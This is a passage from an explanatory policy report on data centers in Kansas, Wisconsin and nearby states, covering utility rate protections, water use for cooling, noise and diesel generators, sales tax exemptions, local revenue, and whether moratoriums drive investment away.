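- The contract lasts at least 12 years, plus up to five years for the customer to build up to full demand.
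- The customer pays a minimum monthly bill based on 80 percent of the demand in its contract, even if it uses less.
- The customer provides collateral equal to two years of minimum bills.
- A customer that leaves early owes all the minimum bills remaining on the contract.
- The customer pays for any system upgrade that only it needs.

Suppose a data center signs up for 600 MW but needs only 200. Its minimum bill is still based on 480 MW. If it closes with nine years left, it owes nine years of minimum bills. But if the company is bankrupt by then, the collateral covers only two of those years, and other customers could have to make up some of the difference.

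The rate came from a unanimous settlement. The negotiators included Google, an industry coalition, the state's consumer advocate and the Sierra Club, so the rate is unlikely to heavily favor either side.

The Kansas Department of Commerce, which recruits data centers, goes further than the regulator in a leaflet for legislators. It calls higher household bills a "myth" and says that large customers are responsible for the transmission upgrades required to serve them. But according to the regulator, Evergy assigns a customer only the upgrades that customer alone needs. The regional grid operator directs wider transmission upgrades, and others who benefit may share the cost. In the leaflet's conclusion, the department says more cautiously that residents have better protection than in many states but that future rate cases still matter.

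On April 24, 2026, the Public Service Commission of Wisconsin approved a data center rate for We Energies, which serves the large projects in Mount Pleasant and Port Washington. Customers above 100 MW must sign up for at least 15 years and pay all the costs of the power plants that serve them, according to the commission's *PSC Overhauls We Energies’ Data Center Tariff* (2026). The utility had proposed a threshold of 500 MW. The Sierra Club, which campaigns against large data centers, argued that smaller ones posed the same risk, and the commissioners agreed to lower the threshold.

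Commissioner Marcus Hawkins said existing customers would probably pay $63 million by 2027, and nearly $100 million by 2028, for transmission lines that data centers need, according to VernonReporter's *Wisconsin regulators*. We Energies therefore overstated its case when it announced that the plan "ensures that no costs" would shift to other customers. The state has only limited power over transmission charges. As a stopgap, the commission required data centers to make a minimum payment toward transmission.

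In its written decision in May, the commission acknowledged that no historical data show how customers this large affect everyone else's rates, as quoted in Clean Wisconsin's *Response of CW to Request of Joint Petitioners for Reopening or Rehearing* (2026). The environmental group was responding to a request to reopen the case that involved Vantage and Cloverleaf, and its outcome is unclear.

The We Energies rate also does not protect customers of Alliant Energy, the utility involved in the failed DeForest project in Dane County. On May 7, regulators approved a separate contract between Alliant and Meta and told Alliant to develop a general rate for large customers, according to the law firm Dorsey.

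The best evidence that data centers can raise electricity bills comes from the PJM grid, which covers much of the mid-Atlantic. An estimate from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, linked data center demand to $9.3 billion in added consumer costs there in 2025. The figure does not predict bills in Kansas or Wisconsin, because none of the four states is in PJM and their utilities recover costs under different rules.

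### Water: evaporative and closed-loop cooling

In Otoe County, Wynee Benedict asked whether there was enough water for a data center. Developers usually answer by promising closed-loop cooling, as Cloverleaf did for Bluestem.

Servers turn nearly all of their electricity into heat. With evaporative cooling, warm water from the building flows through a tower, where some of it evaporates and carries the heat away. The operator has to replace the water that evaporates, and also drain and replace some of the rest because minerals build up in it.

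In a closed loop, the same fluid circulates through sealed pipes, picking up heat from the servers and releasing it outdoors through coils, with help from fans and sometimes refrigeration equipment. The system needs little new water once it is full, but the fans and refrigeration use more electricity.

The term "closed loop" can mislead, because a sealed loop inside the building can still pass its heat to an evaporative tower outside, which consumes water. A county that wants to protect its wells would do better to limit the gallons a site may use than to require a closed loop.

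Estimates for a 100 MW site vary widely. The table compares International Energy Agency figures cited by the Kansas Legislative Research Department with figures from *Data Centers in Kansas*, a presentation by Hughes, a state commerce official.

| Estimate for a 100 MW site | Gallons a day | Gallons a year |
|---|---|---|
| International Energy Agency, average of cooling types, on site only | 190,000 | 69 million |
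| International Energy Agency, including water used elsewhere | 530,000 | 193 million |
| Hughes, evaporative cooling | 1–3 million | 365 million–1.1 billion |
| Hughes, air cooling | 12,000 | 4.4 million |
| Hughes, liquid cooling at the chip | nearly zero | nearly zero |

The agency's average includes sites that use hardly any water, which explains part of the gap. Hughes's range may also reflect water use on hot days more than on typical days, so his yearly totals are best treated as an upper limit. He works for the department that recruits data centers and had no obvious reason to exaggerate their water use.

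Kansas's chief water engineer said that a million gallons a day for a year is about what six circles of irrigated corn need. The average 100 MW site would therefore use about as much water on site as one circle, while an evaporative site could use as much as 6 to 18 circles. Either amount is small for Kansas as a whole, where irrigation takes about 85 percent of the water, but it could still be a serious problem for a neighbor whose well draws on the same part of an aquifer.

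A site that used almost no water for cooling would use up to 69 million gallons a year less than the average site. Hughes lists higher energy use as a drawback of air cooling but gives no figure. If switching to air cooling raised a 100 MW site's electricity consumption by 10 percent, the site would need another 87,600 megawatt-hours a year, enough for about 8,500 households.

Generating that electricity would also take water. The agency's figures imply that a 100 MW site accounts for about 340,000 gallons of water use a day elsewhere, presumably mostly at power plants. Ten percent more electricity would add about 34,000 gallons, far less than the 190,000 saved at the site. Total water use would therefore fall, though the savings would be local and the extra demand for power may affect everyone on the grid.

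Wisconsin has the most reassuring local figures on water. Microsoft's Mount Pleasant campus is projected to use 8.4 million gallons a year when fully operational, according to the Wisconsin Policy Forum. The utility that supplies it sold 2.3 billion gallons less in 2025 than in 2000. Statewide, water withdrawals fell by almost 24 percent between 2011 and 2024. Fears that data centers will drain eastern Wisconsin look exaggerated, though a rural county that depends on wells is in a much worse position than a city utility with water to spare.

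A 2025 Minnesota law, HF 16, requires a permit for data centers that use more than 100 million gallons of water a year. A 100 MW site with average on-site use would fall below that threshold, but one with evaporative cooling at Hughes's rates would be well above it.

### Noise and diesel exhaust

Residents feared a constant hum from cooling equipment and louder noise from generators. In a leaflet, the Kansas Department of Commerce accepts that noise is a legitimate concern but compares it to the noise from other industrial cooling equipment. The department puts typical outdoor cooling equipment at 55 to 75 decibels at the source and says generator tests can be louder.

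A noise level given at the source is a poor guide to what a neighbor will hear, because sound fades with distance and a large campus has many machines. The sound study for DAMAC's warehouse in Edgerton was more useful because it estimated noise at the property line and the nearest home. But the study was a computer model paid for by the developer, so a city would need measurements after opening to know whether the estimates were right.

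Decibel limits can also miss low-frequency noise. The Kansas Legislative Research Department cites a representative of the National Parks Conservation Association, an advocacy group, who said that low-frequency data center noise is hard to measure with a decibel meter. This is correct, because the most common decibel scale gives low frequencies less weight. A site could therefore meet its limit while people nearby still heard a hum. A local government can deal with this by setting a separate limit for low-frequency sound.

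Backup diesel generators run when the grid fails and during regular tests. The long-standing federal rule for emergency engines doesn't limit how long they can run in an emergency, but it allows only 100 hours a year for testing and maintenance. Up to 50 of those hours can go to certain non-emergency uses. State air permits can be stricter, and local rules can restrict the time of day the generators run.

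The federal limit applies to each engine separately, so it does much less to limit the total time neighbors hear engines running. DAMAC planned to test its 60 generators every month, four at a time, which would take 15 rounds. If each round lasted half an hour, each generator would run six hours a year for these tests, but neighbors would hear 90 hours of testing. That made DAMAC's offer to restrict its testing hours worth putting in writing.

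Diesel exhaust contains fine particles and nitrogen oxides, which can irritate the lungs. Emissions from short tests should be modest, but a site might run dozens of engines at once during a long outage. A gas plant built to supply a data center, such as the one planned for the Google project, would matter more for yearly emissions because it would run most of the time. There appear to be no published air quality measurements around data centers in the four states that would show how much either source matters.

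### The sales tax states give up

Supporters promised tax revenue, while opponents objected to tax exemptions such as the one in Kansas's SB 98. Both had a point, because the local government collects property tax on a data center, while the state gives up sales tax on its equipment.

The clearest estimate of lost sales tax revenue is from Wisconsin, where the nonpartisan Legislative Fiscal Bureau calculated in March 2026 that the state would forgo $1.5 billion while four data center projects were under construction and $369 million a year after that. The projects are Microsoft's in Mount Pleasant, Vantage's in Port Washington, Meta's in Beaver Dam and a much smaller one for Epic in Verona, according to Wisconsin Watch (2026).

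Legislators had little idea how much the exemption would cost when they passed it in 2023. Walters (2026) reported in *The State of Politics* that the official budget summary listed the cost as unknown. The state's only worked example was a $215.5 million data center that would save $8.5 million in tax during construction. The four projects total $36.9 billion, about 170 times the value of the data center in that example.

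The estimate assumes that the companies build everything they have announced. They saved only about $11 million in taxes for 2024 and at least $12 million for 2025, according to *Data center tax exemption could give away billions* (2026), a critical blog post that quotes the bureau's memo at length.

Walters attributes the $369 million a year to the exemption for electricity. But at Wisconsin's 5 percent rate, that much tax would require about $7.4 billion in purchases a year, far more than the electricity is likely to cost. Most of the $369 million must come from exempting replacement servers and other equipment.

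Without the exemption, the state might not have collected the full $1.5 billion, because some of the projects could have gone elsewhere. Ross Milton, an economist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, thought it quite likely that the data centers would not have come without it. Jason Stein of the Wisconsin Policy Forum thought the same could be true of most of the investment.

Studies in other states disagree about how much the exemptions matter:

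- **Virginia, 2019:** A study for the legislature estimated that 90 percent of data center construction depended on the state's exemption.
- **Minnesota, 2025:** Justice and Shepherd (2025), in *Tax Expenditure Evaluation*, estimated that the exemption accounted for 50 percent of construction in 2013 but only 24 percent in 2024, as more states offered the same thing.
- **Georgia, 2025:** The Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts (2025) reported an estimate of 30 percent.

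The Minnesota study is probably the best guide for the four states because it is recent, covers one of them and uses far more data than the Virginia study. If half to three-quarters of Wisconsin's projects would have come anyway, the state's real loss during construction would be about $750 million to $1.1 billion. This range is rough because a few enormous projects may not follow the pattern of many smaller ones.

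Stein said Wisconsin had a good chance of recovering the money through taxes on workers, builders and utilities. But Justice and Shepherd found that Minnesota's exemption cost the state more than it brought in every year from 2013 to 2024. The gap in 2024 was $54 million.

This method overstates the loss because it counts tax forgone on projects that would not have come without the exemption. Counting only the 76 percent that would have come anyway reduces that year's loss to about $37 million.

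The free-market Badger Institute's *Sales tax exemption isn’t a subsidy but a common shield* argues that Wisconsin already exempts other businesses' equipment, often with fewer conditions. The case for treating data centers the same way is reasonable, since taxes on equipment can raise prices for customers. But the state still has to replace the lost revenue or spend less.

Politicians in both parties have turned against Wisconsin's tax exemption for data centers. Redman's *Republicans Move To Repeal Data Center Tax Break They Once Championed* (2026) reported that Republicans introduced a bill in October to repeal it. Both candidates for governor supported repeal before the November election. WisBusiness' *Dem legislative leaders plan new guardrails on data centers* (2026) reported that the Democrats who will lead the new legislature plan stricter rules for data centers but do not favor a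 moratorium.

### Permanent jobs and local revenue

Data centers create many construction jobs but few permanent ones, as even the Kansas Department of Commerce accepts. Minnesota's qualifying data centers had about 677 permanent jobs by 2022. The state gave up about $1.05 billion in sales tax from 2013 through 2024, or roughly $1.5 million per job. In Washington State, companies using an exemption for urban data centers reported adding 53 family-wage jobs and saved about $42.4 million in tax, according to the Washington State Legislature's *2026 tax preference review* (2026). That is $800,000 per job. Neither figure includes construction or supplier jobs.

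The case for local property tax benefits is stronger. The Wisconsin Policy Forum reviewed agreements in Mount Pleasant, Port Washington and Beaver Dam, along with proposed deals for projects that fell through. It found that communities were generally getting reasonable terms, including guaranteed property values, limits on municipal borrowing and incentives that depended on the project's performance.

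UW–Madison Extension (2026) warns that communities can wait 20 years for the full increase in tax revenue from a data center because of how they finance the project. They also come to depend heavily on one taxpayer.

The Kansas leaflet cites much larger sums in Virginia, including about $663 million in local tax revenue in Loudoun County in 2022. That comparison is misleading for Kansas because Loudoun has one of the world's largest concentrations of data centers and gets most of this revenue by taxing the computer equipment inside them. Kansas generally exempts commercial equipment bought since mid-2006 from property tax, so a county there would rely mainly on taxing the land and buildings. The leaflet does say that revenue depends on how a deal is structured.

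### Whether a pause drives investment away

Tenaska and Wisconsin's main business lobby both warned that moratoriums deter investors, as did Robert Montejo, the developers' lawyer who spoke to S&P Global. None of them is known to have offered data, and all speak for businesses that would benefit from fewer delays.

The warning is plausible for a single data center. Hansen explained in the background report for the Dane County board that developers can choose among many locations because customers reach the data over the internet. Developers look for electricity, water, existing infrastructure, cheap land and tax incentives. A developer with two equally good sites might well drop the one with a moratorium.

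Canceled projects are weak evidence that moratoriums drive developers away, because developers also leave places that have no moratorium. DeForest lost the QTS project months before Dane County adopted its moratorium, and Gardner, Kansas, lost Beale's project without ever adopting one. Public opposition can cause both a moratorium and a developer's departure, so it is hard to tell how much the moratorium itself mattered.

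Some of the investment that seems to leave may never have been firm. The Kansas Department of Commerce says technology companies commonly consider several sites at once and that many inquiries are only early market research. Hughes says speculative developers tie up land and power before they have a customer. He counted 20 open data center projects in Kansas worth $25.4 billion in total, some of which may never be built.

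The tax studies come closest to showing what makes developers change their plans. If about three-quarters of Minnesota's recent data center construction would have gone ahead without a valuable sales tax exemption, developers may also tolerate a short pause at a good site. The comparison is limited, because a company racing to open may mind losing a year more than paying sales tax.

Nobody appears to have published a proper test, which would compare similar counties with and without moratoriums and follow applications, construction and other business investment for several years. The test would also need to count effects on businesses already in the area. Ed Irvine, who owns a winery near the Bluestem site, feared that a data center could hurt his business (O'Shea Becker, 2026, *Leavenworth County farmers concerned proposed data center could threaten crops, local business*).
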